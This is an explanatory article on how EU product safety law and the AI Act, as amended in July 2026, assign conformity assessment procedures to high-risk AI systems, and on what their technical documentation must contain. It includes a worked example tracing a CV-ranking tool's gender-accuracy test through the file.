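# Conformity assessment of AI systems under product safety regulation

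## How product safety law checks a product before it is sold

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets its legal requirements. In the European Union, the maker of a toy, a lift or an industrial robot must complete this process before the product first goes on sale. In some cases the maker can do this alone, and in others an outside body must check the work. The AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, extends the duty to high-risk AI systems. These are systems that must meet the Act's requirements because they have a listed use, such as recruitment, or a safety role in a regulated product.

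An assessor can examine the system itself, by reading its technical file and testing it, or audit the organisation that built it, on the theory that a company with sound procedures will make sound products. EU product law has offered both approaches for decades. Much of the argument over assessing AI is about how much of the evidence should come from each.

The EU's general method is the New Legislative Framework, which was founded by two acts in July 2008. A regulation on accreditation put the bodies that assess products under public supervision, and the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) gave lawmakers a set of standard clauses to copy into the laws on particular products. A third act, on market surveillance, followed in 2019. The European Commission calls the Decision "a template for future product harmonisation legislation", and its clauses bind manufacturers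 only when they are copied into laws on products such as toys or machinery. Legislators may depart from the Decision if they can justify doing so. The medical device laws do depart from it, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have their own assessment procedures.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

Legislators begin by setting essential requirements. Under the Decision, they should state these as results to achieve and avoid technical detail where they can. For example, a law on machines might require that a blade cannot reach the operator's hand but let the engineer choose the thickness of the guard. The requirements must still be precise enough to create binding obligations and to let someone assess a product against them when no technical standard exists.

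The technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but makers have an incentive to use them. A product that meets a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A maker who prefers another solution has to describe it in the product's file and show that it meets the requirement.

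The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the standard does not meet the law's requirements. Orgalim, the association of Europe's technology industries, accepts in *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026) that a manufacturer that follows standards must still assess all the risks of its product, because otherwise it cannot know which requirements apply or which standards fit.

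The maker collects the evidence in the technical documentation. For an ordinary product, this file holds a general description, design drawings with explanations, a risk analysis, a list of standards applied, calculation results and test reports. The standard clauses require the maker to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the product goes on the market.

The next step is the assessment, which remains the maker's legal duty no matter who performs it. The European Parliament and Council explain in their recitals that the maker knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to carry out the procedure. The maker keeps this duty even if it subcontracts the design or production, according to *Conformity assessment*, a European Union guidance page for manufacturers.

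When a law requires an outside assessor, the maker chooses a notified body and applies to it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who are under contract to the companies they assess. The standard clauses offer some protection against makers shopping around for a certificate. The applicant must declare in writing that no other notified body has the same application, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others.

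Once the procedure has shown that the product complies, the maker signs a declaration of conformity. A single declaration covers every EU product law that applies. It identifies the product, lists the standards used and, where a notified body took part, names the body and its certificate. The maker takes responsibility for the product's compliance by drawing up the declaration.

The maker then affixes the CE marking. Under a 1993 Council decision, the marking symbolises that the product reaches the required level of protection and indicates that its maker has gone through all the evaluation procedures. It is not a sign of outside approval. A notified body's number follows the letters only if that body took part in controlling production. If the maker controlled production alone, the product carries the letters without a number, even if a notified body examined its design.

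Once a product is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can ask for its technical file, evaluate the product, and order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also act against a product that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

These later checks are sparse. Ashton reports in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is some 46,000 products a year in a union of about 450 million people. In a 2025 operation on toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces, authorities found a non-compliance rate of 55%, and laboratory tests found 84% of products dangerous. The operation targeted imports with a particular risk of non-compliance, so these rates are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

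Some surveillance checks only a product's listing, not the product itself. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a sweep in which authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for required information, such as the name of a responsible person in the EU. More than four in ten listings lacked some of it. The assessment before sale is probably the only close examination most products get.

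### The menu of modules

The European Parliament and Council left it to each sector's law to set how demanding the conformity assessment should be. They supplied a set of procedures to choose from, called modules and lettered A to H, which replaced a similar set from 1993. For each kind of product, legislators choose which modules to allow based on the type and degree of risk, and they should avoid modules that are too burdensome for the risks.

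| Module | Who assesses | What the assessor examines | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Maker | Design and production, against the technical documentation | None |
| B: type examination | Notified body | Design documents, a specimen, or both | Type-examination certificate |
| C: conformity to type | Maker | Whether production matches the approved type | None beyond module B's |
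| D: production quality assurance | Notified body | Maker's quality system for production, final inspection and testing | Quality system approval |
| E: product quality assurance | Notified body | Maker's quality system for final inspection and testing | Quality system approval |
| F: product verification | Notified body | Every unit, or a random sample from each lot | Certificate of conformity |
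| G: unit verification | Notified body | One individual product | Certificate of conformity |
| H: full quality assurance | Notified body | Maker's quality system for design, production, final inspection and testing | Quality system approval |
| H1: full quality assurance plus design examination | Notified body | The same quality system, and the product's design | Quality system approval and design-examination certificate |

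Module B covers only the design, so a law pairs it with module C, D, E or F, which cover whether the manufactured products match the approved type. Modules D1, E1 and F1 omit the type examination and require the manufacturer to draw up technical documentation instead. Modules A1, A2, C1 and C2 add product tests or random checks, carried out by a notified body or by an accredited unit within the manufacturer's company.

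Module A is the most disputed module. Orgalim strongly objects to the view that it is an "opt-out" from outside assessment, and wants it to remain the default. The 2008 text partly supports this position. It treats module A as a complete procedure and requires the maker to compile the same basic file as under the other modules. But its article on choosing modules sets no default and requires legislators to match the module to the risk. Under module A, nobody outside the company has to look at the file unless an authority later asks for it. This matters because authorities check few products.

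### Evidence about the product and evidence about its maker

The notified body examines products in modules B, F and G, whether as a design, a specimen, a batch or a single machine, and examines the company in modules D, E and H. Evidence about AI divides in the same way. Per-system evidence concerns one AI system and includes its technical documentation and test results. Per-organisation evidence concerns how a provider works across all its systems, and comes chiefly from an audit of its quality management system. A quality management system consists of the documented policies, procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. A provider, the AI Act's counterpart to a manufacturer, is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

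Under Module H, the assessment rests largely on the maker's organisation. The maker submits its quality system documents and the technical documentation for one model of each category of product it intends to make. The audit team must visit the maker's premises and include at least one person with experience of the product technology. The team reads the model's technical documentation to verify that the maker can identify the legal requirements and carry out the right examinations, but it does not approve the model. Once the quality system is approved, the notified body carries out periodic surveillance audits to check that the maker still applies it. The notified body may also visit unannounced and test products to check that the quality system works.

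A test result can be evidence about the products or about the company's controls, depending on the module. If a sampled product fails under module F, the notified body may reject the whole lot. The same failure during a module H visit is a sign that the company's controls have weakened and may have missed other defects.

The presumption of conformity also applies to quality systems. The notified body presumes that the parts of a quality system that follow the relevant harmonised standard meet the legal requirements for such systems. The Decision's summary of the modules refers to ISO 9001:2000, a general quality management standard, but excludes its requirements on customer satisfaction and continual improvement.

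Suppose a firm makes forty models of pump. Under module B, a notified body must examine the design of each type. Under module H, one approval of the firm's quality system can cover the whole category, and the auditors may have read the file for only one pump. If the firm later redesigns a pump for which it holds a type-examination certificate, it must report any modification that may affect compliance and obtain an additional approval. Under module H, it must report changes to its quality system but does not have to report the redesign itself. Under module H1, the notified body examines the design as well as the quality system and must approve later design modifications that may affect compliance. A law that combines module B with module D also requires both a design examination and a quality system audit, but the audit covers production rather than design.

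Where outside assessment is compulsory, the European Parliament and Council told legislators to consider manufacturers' need to choose between quality assurance modules, which audit the company, and product certification modules, which examine the product. The general framework therefore allows either kind of evidence to substitute for the other, and the manufacturer often decides which to produce. The recitals justify offering a choice of modules on grounds of proportionality, consistency between sectors and avoiding unnecessary burdens, but cite no finding that the two kinds of assessment protect equally well.

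### Carrying the method over to AI

The drafters of the AI Act adopted the whole sequence, from essential requirements through harmonised standards and assessment to the CE marking. According to Jacobs and colleagues, they did so because many AI systems would be part of products that already needed an assessment, and the Commission wanted to spare their makers a second one. With a common template, the AI requirements could be incorporated into the existing procedures. Where the Act has its own procedure involving a notified body, that procedure largely mirrors module H1.

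The framework suits software less well than pumps. Modules C to F check whether manufactured units match the approved design, which is hardly a problem when copying software. Software changes after sale, however, and Ashton notes that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. Ashton's point is about recycled and repaired goods, but it applies more strongly to a system that its provider can update every week. The European Commission revised its guide to the framework, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), to deal with software specifically, though the guide has no legal force, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out in *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide*.

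The AI Act's larger novelty is its coverage of fundamental rights. The 2008 framework covers consumer protection, the environment and other public interests as well as safety, but its procedures suit properties that an engineer can measure on the object, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts. The AI Act requires assessment of systems used in employment, education and law enforcement, where the harm may be an unfair refusal rather than an injury. Whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly depends on who applies, what the employer does with the scores, and which of several competing measures of fairness the assessor uses. A provider can test for some of this before sale, using data that resemble the expected applicants. The rest depends on the employer, whom the assessment does not cover.

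## Which assessment procedure an AI system must follow

Article 43 of the AI Act assigns each high-risk system an assessment procedure based on the system's purpose and the product, if any, it belongs to. Only providers of biometric systems and makers of some regulated products can choose between procedures.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of Article 43 in July 2026, and most earlier guides describe the old version. Even the European Commission's online copy, *Article 43*, has the 2024 wording, under a notice that it is out of date. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act*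 (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, says the two institutions adopted it on 29 May. This is probably a slip for 29 June, since both recorded decisions came after 29 May.

### Four questions, in order

The Act requires an assessment only for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must undergo third-party assessment under one of the safety laws in Annex I. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can sometimes avoid high-risk status for a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, but must still register the system, and authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning.

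For a high-risk system, the provider can find the right procedure by answering four questions in this order:

1. Does the AI belong to a product under a law in Section B of Annex I, such as a car, an aircraft or, since July 2026, a machine? If so, Article 43 does not apply, and the product's own law governs the assessment.
2. Does it belong to a product under a law in Section A, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.
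3. Is it a biometric system? If so, it needs a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and prefers to assess the system itself.
4. Does it have any other listed use? If so, the provider assesses it by internal control.

An AI system can have a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act and also be a product covered by Section A of Annex I. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency has a listed use and may also be a medical device. Since July, Article 43(3) has required systems that fall into both categories to follow the assessment procedure for the product.

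### Internal control for most listed uses

The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs for an employer uses internal control, because the tool is high-risk but is neither biometric nor part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, includes CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI. The provider cannot argue that the risk is insignificant, because the law always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

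This procedure, set out in *Annex VI* of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the technical documentation.

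Internal control therefore requires evidence about both the organisation and the system. In the last check, the provider confirms that its developers worked in the way the file describes. If the CV tool's file describes a fairness test on 10,000 past applications, for example, the provider has to confirm that the developers ran the test as described. A company with a good tool but a false file should fail this check, whereas a biased ranking tool should fail the earlier examination of the documentation, even if the company is well run.

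The obvious weakness of internal control is that the same company produces all the evidence and judges it. The provider of the CV tool may use this procedure even if no harmonised standard exists. It cannot choose the Act's notified body procedure instead, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every listed use outside biometrics. It can pay for a private audit, but the audit does not count as a conformity assessment under the Act.

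Under Article 43(6), the Commission can bring the other seven areas under the notified body procedure, or parts of it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could therefore keep internal control because notified bodies lack capacity, even if internal control worked badly.

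### Biometric systems

Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A company that sells cameras and software to pick out individuals in a stadium crowd by comparing their faces with a database is providing a remote identification system. It may assess the system by internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are lacking.

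The provider must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied the available specifications. The notified body then assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. A provider that has fully applied the standards or specifications can still choose to use a notified body.

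If the rules applied today, the stadium system would need assessment by a notified body. The European Parliament reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management systems, had been published by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. That standard does not allow the provider to use internal control, because the condition in Article 43(1) concerns the requirements for the AI system itself. If the missing standards are published before the rules take effect in December 2027, the same system could go on sale without any outside assessment.

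Article 43(1) in effect lets a standard substitute for an outside assessor. This seems reasonable for a property such as the false match rate, where a standard could specify the test data, the method and the acceptable result. The substitution is harder to justify if a standard leaves the provider to decide which errors are tolerable and for whom, because under internal control nobody else reviews that decision before sale.

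A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for providers that sell to law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or to EU institutions, so these providers cannot choose their own. This removes the commercial tie between provider and assessor, but the authority might later have to investigate a system it had approved. Some police systems will never reach assessment because the Act bans real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places, with narrow exceptions.

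Another exception applies to some large AI developers and online platforms. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing and testing it before sale. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

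Few systems will need this procedure. Most listed uses involve no third party, and the rule for models and systems from the same developer excludes AI related to products in Annex I. The main remaining cases are biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The company still pays the notified body directly, but it applies to the Commission, which can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. This partly answers the criticism that assessors depend on the companies they assess.

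### When AI counts as a product's safety component

AI built into a product enters the product route only if it is a safety component. The 2024 definition covered any component that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property. The July amendment kept both tests but specified that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. It also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

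The European Union explains in the recitals that the old definition risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. The change is modest, though, because the new Article 6(1b) keeps the test of what happens when the AI fails, which does not depend on how a provider describes the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household heating. AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns a family's routine and sets the heating schedule is not a safety component, because a fault would just leave people uncomfortable or with a larger bill.

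The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, but its definition of a safety function is almost the same as the one legislators adopted. In a companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if the law covering the product also requires a third-party assessment. Article 6(1c), another July addition, excludes assessments required solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

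The maker of certain toys may assess its own product, but only if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission still treats these toys as requiring third-party assessment, so the AI in them can be high-risk whichever procedure the maker chooses. It reasons that a law already singles out a product for closer scrutiny if it allows self-assessment only when the maker follows the standards. The same position appears in the recitals of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation. If a law allows self-assessment (module A) without that condition, the product would presumably not count as requiring third-party assessment.

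### What changed in Article 43(3)

Software that reads chest scans for signs of cancer is a medical device, and EU law requires a notified body to assess it. The provider follows the medical device procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. This was already the rule in 2024. The table compares the two versions of Article 43(3).

| Subject | 2024 wording | Wording since July 2026 |
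|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the AI system | Part of the product's assessment | Unchanged |
| Provisions taken from Annex VII | Points 4.3 to 4.5 and part of 4.6, on examining the technical documentation and the system | The same, plus point 3 on assessing the quality management system and point 5 on its surveillance |
| Self-assessment, where the product's law allows it to makers that apply harmonised standards | Only if the maker also applies standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements | Same condition, with a statement that high-risk AI does not by itself force third-party assessment |
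| AI that also has a listed use | No rule | The product's procedure prevails |
| Notified bodies under product laws | May assess the AI if authorities have checked them against certain AI Act criteria | Same, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 |

Adding points 3 and 5 of Annex VII is the most important change for the balance between evidence about the AI system and evidence about its provider. In 2024, legislators included only the parts of Annex VII that deal with an individual AI system. Providers already had to have a quality management system, but Article 43(3) did not require anyone to assess it when the AI was part of a product. The assessment must now cover the quality management system, and surveillance audits follow.

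The European Union calls this a "technical correction" that aligns the assessment with providers' existing duties. That is probably fair for the maker of the cancer software, because medical device procedures normally include a quality system audit already, and the provider may build the AI elements into its existing system. The change could matter more to a maker that relies on modules B and F, which include no audit of the company. If its product contains high-risk AI, the assessment must now cover the maker's organisation as well. Every route in Article 43 therefore now requires both kinds of evidence, and the routes differ mainly in who examines it.

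The amended text does not spell out how points 3 and 5 apply to makers that assess their own products. These points describe work that a notified body does, such as approving a quality management system and returning to audit it. Article 43(3) applies them to the whole product route, but a maker that lawfully self-assesses has no notified body. The most natural reading is that the maker checks its own quality management system, as under internal control.

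The 2024 wording on self-assessment spoke of makers that "opt out" of third-party assessment, a term to which Orgalim objects. The new wording drops the term and adds that makers need not choose a third-party procedure just because their product contains high-risk AI. But a toymaker may still assess its own toy only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, as well as the standards for toys. Until there are standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, a toy that its maker could otherwise self-assess will need a notified body because of its AI.

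### Reducing duplicated requirements

Before the amendment, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of digital technology companies, complained that makers of industrial robots and AI-enabled medical devices had to put the same product through two separate conformity assessments. The 2024 wording does not really support this, because it made the AI requirements part of the product's assessment. The association's complaint about overlapping rules on documentation, risk management and quality management is stronger.

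Legislators responded with a new Article 2(13). If a Section A law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement, the Commission can limit that requirement for the systems concerned. It must specify the systems, requirements and conditions in delegated acts by 2 August 2027, without lowering the overall level of protection. The full requirements apply until it adopts those acts.

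The Commission may limit the requirements for AI systems in Articles 9 to 15 and the duties in Articles 17 to 25, including the Article 17 duty to have a quality management system. The legislators added an assessment of that system to the product route, but they also allowed the Commission to scale back the underlying duty where a product law already has an equivalent one. Medical devices are an obvious candidate for this reduction.

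### Machinery moves to Section B

The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and slows or stops the robot. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. When the Commission published the draft, machinery was in Section A, and the AI Act's requirements would have applied to this system directly. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B, so those requirements will apply only through the Machinery Regulation.

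The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says that in practice a manufacturer should not have to assess the safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law.

The robot's assessment procedure depends on how its vision system works. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The maker can choose type examination, full quality assurance or verification of each unit, so its evidence can be mainly about the component or mainly about the company. It is less certain whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If it does not, the system would probably count as a protective device that detects people, which the maker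 may assess itself if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements.

The Commission must still add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery law has its own standards or common specifications for AI, a system that complies with those under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the new machinery requirements.

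The new rules must also reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management systems, record-keeping through logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. These will go into an annex of health and safety requirements for designing and building machines, which is an awkward place for duties about how a company organises its work. How the rules are worded could affect how closely anyone checks a robot maker's quality management system for AI, since type examination doesn't include a company audit.

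DIGITALEUROPE reports that testing and certification bodies had warned that moving product laws out of Section A would create a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. These bodies earn their income from assessments, and the AI requirements do not apply until 2 August 2028 even for products that remain in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the robot maker will face equivalent requirements no later than it would have without the move. But the amending regulation has no fallback if the Commission is late, and Parliament or the Council could object to a delegated act. The warning about a gap is therefore reasonable, though ten years seems too long.

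### When the rules start to apply

The rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as the CV tool and the stadium system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as the cancer software. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities they need.

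The postponement covers the Act's sections on classification, requirements and the duties of providers. Article 43 is in a different section, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. This has no practical effect, because providers do not yet have to meet the requirements that an assessment would check.

The start date is less clear for a system that has a listed use and is also part of a Section A product, such as the emergency triage software. The July amendment specifies which procedure the software must follow but not which date applies. On a literal reading, the rules for listed uses would apply to it from December 2027, eight months before the rules for products.

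A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a company that sells its first copy of a CV tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

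## The technical documentation kept for each AI system

Under any procedure Article 43 prescribes, the assessor works from a file about the AI system. The European Commission's consolidated *Article 11* requires the provider to write this technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for an authority or notified body to check. For AI in a Section A product, such as a medical device, the provider keeps a single file covering both the Act and the product's own safety law.

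The technical documentation is the Act's main source of evidence about each system, but much of it covers how people worked, such as why the developers chose one design over another. A provider that kept poor records during development will struggle to write this documentation afterwards.

### What the file contains

The European Commission's copy of *Annex IV* lists nine items that a file must contain, as far as they apply to the system.

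The technical documentation starts with a general description of the system. This covers its intended purpose, its version, the hardware and software it works with, the form in which customers receive it, and the instructions for use. An assessor uses the intended purpose to decide which evidence is relevant, since test results from hiring warehouse workers show little about a tool for hiring surgeons. The assessor uses the version number to check that the provider tested the version it is selling.

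The longest item covers development. The provider must explain its methods, including any use of pre-trained systems or outside tools, and the system's logic and architecture. It must also give the reasons for its main design choices and state any trade-offs it made and what the system optimises for. This last detail can reveal differences that a customer might be unable to detect. For example, a CV tool that predicts whom past recruiters would have hired is likely to copy their prejudices, while one that predicts job performance may not.

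The same item covers where the provider obtained the data and how it selected, cleaned and labelled them. An assessor can use this information to check whether the people in the training data resemble those the system will be used on. Annex IV requires only a description of the data, so an assessor who doubts the description has to examine the system.

The provider must assess what people need to supervise the system and interpret its output. If the system ranks job applicants, an assessor can tell from the documentation whether a recruiter gets an explanation of a low ranking and can override it, but not whether a recruiter with 300 applications to read in an afternoon will override it.

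The provider must also describe its cybersecurity measures and its tests, including the test data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impact. It must include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Of everything in the file, these logs and reports come closest to direct evidence of how the system behaves.

The documentation also covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its expected overall accuracy, its accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must separately explain why the performance metrics suit the system. An assessor can see from these entries whether the system performs poorly for some groups despite good overall accuracy.

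The file must describe the risk management system in detail. Comparing the recorded risks with the test reports is probably the quickest way to find gaps, because a serious risk without a matching test stands out. A list of relevant changes over the system's life helps the assessor judge whether older test results still apply.

The provider then lists the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. For now this description will be long, since most of the standards are still unpublished. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers providers to international standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 on bias. These standards can guide a provider but carry no presumption of conformity, so the assessor must judge whether the provider's solution meets the requirements.

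The last two items are a copy of the declaration of conformity, which shows who takes legal responsibility but little else, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale. The monitoring plan shows what problems the provider will be able to notice. For example, if employers never report whom they interviewed, the provider of a CV tool will have trouble detecting that its rankings have become less accurate. In July 2026 the European Union decided not to introduce a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

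### Who can see the file

As with other products, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years, according to the text of Article 18 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. The same period applies to its quality management documents, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies. If the procedure involves a notified body, that body reads the file. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep documents and explain their systems, and can fine them for giving misleading information.

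National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation if they need it for their work. Under the July amendment, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if necessary. An equality body investigating a CV tool could, for example, obtain the tool's test results for different groups.

The Act gives employers and job applicants no general right to see the file. Employers receive the instructions for use, but applicants do not. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports that little or no AI Act documentation of real systems is public, perhaps because of confidentiality or legal privilege. Outside researchers therefore have almost no real files to study.

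### Tracing one requirement through the file

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks CVs, and an assessor wants to know whether it is equally accurate for men and women. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and Article 13 requires the provider to tell users how accurate the system is, including for specific groups where appropriate. The table traces the accuracy requirement through an invented file.

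| Step | Part of Annex IV | Entry in the file | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Point 5 | The tool may rank qualified women too low, because past recruiters penalised career breaks | The provider never considered age or ethnic origin |
| Design decision | Point 2(b) | Remove employment gaps from the inputs, and accept a difference of at most 5 percentage points between men and women | The file gives no reason for the 5-point limit, or other inputs still reveal career breaks |
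| Test | Point 2(g) | Measure how many qualified applicants the tool shortlists from 10,000 past applications | The provider tested an older version, or applicants unlike its customers' |
| Result | Points 2(g) and 3 | The tool shortlists 80% of qualified men and 77% of qualified women | Results for some groups rest on very few people |
| Instructions for use | Point 1(h) | Both percentages, and the types of job tested | The employer sees only the overall average |

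In this example, 5,000 men and 5,000 women applied. Recruiters who had not seen the tool's rankings judged 1,200 of the men and 800 of the women to be qualified. The tool shortlisted 960 of the qualified men (80%) and 616 of the qualified women (77%), so the difference of three percentage points is within the provider's limit.

Now suppose that 60 of the qualified applicants were over 55 and the tool shortlisted 39 of them, or 65%. A provider that had recorded only the risk to women might never calculate this rate, and its file would still look complete. Even if it did calculate the rate, it would need to test the tool on more older applicants, because with only 60 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 77%.

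The result also depends on which measure the provider chooses. A perfect tool, which shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else, would pick 24% of all the men and 16% of all the women. It would pass the provider's test but show an eight-point gap on a test that compared shares of all applicants. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice, but the Act does not specify which measure is right. A harmonised standard might help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes bias management as critical for recruitment tools, but the draft standard on it had not reached public consultation when the paper was written in April 2026.

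Records of bias tests involving ethnic origin may be incomplete because of privacy law. The amended Act lets providers use such sensitive data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An authority that questions the result years later may find a signed report but not the data needed to repeat the test.

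### Information from suppliers

Many providers will build their CV tool on another company's language model and not know how that company chose its training data. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

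Article 25(2) applies when a company takes over responsibility for an existing system. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. It does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

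That exception is broad, and a cautious chatbot company could put such a clause in its standard terms. The employer might still rely on Article 25(4), but it would have to negotiate an agreement with a much larger company. The amendment does strengthen the employer's position by making breaches of both paragraphs subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. Long supply chains remain a problem. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. If the model company bought its data from someone else, the employer's supplier may not have the answer either.

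### Organising the file as an argument

An assessor can use Annex IV as a checklist, but Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance, which a complete set of documents may not do. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a format for this purpose called an assurance case, or a safety case where it concerns safety. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The argument's main claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results.

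For the CV tool, the main claim might be that it ranks qualified men and women about equally well for the jobs it is meant for. This depends on three narrower claims: that the recruiters judged fairly who was qualified, that the applicants in the test resemble the customers' applicants, and that the results hold for the version on sale. The provider must support each one. On a checklist, the provider could truthfully answer "yes" to having tested accuracy by sex even if all three were false.

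*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence: tests of behaviour, comparisons with a human or another system, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, and explanations of how a model works internally. An assurance case makes it easier to see when a provider has used a weak kind of evidence for an important claim, such as an expert's opinion where a test was possible.

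Checklists take little work to complete, make files from different companies easy to compare, and expose omissions that a fluent argument might hide. An assurance case takes more skill to write and to criticise, and its author has an interest in the conclusion. A provider can use Annex IV as a checklist to make sure that nothing is missing and an assurance case to explain why the contents are enough. The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but *DEMM-Bench* (2026) describes how the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute have built guidance on explaining AI around claims, arguments and evidence.

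### Templates and automated drafting

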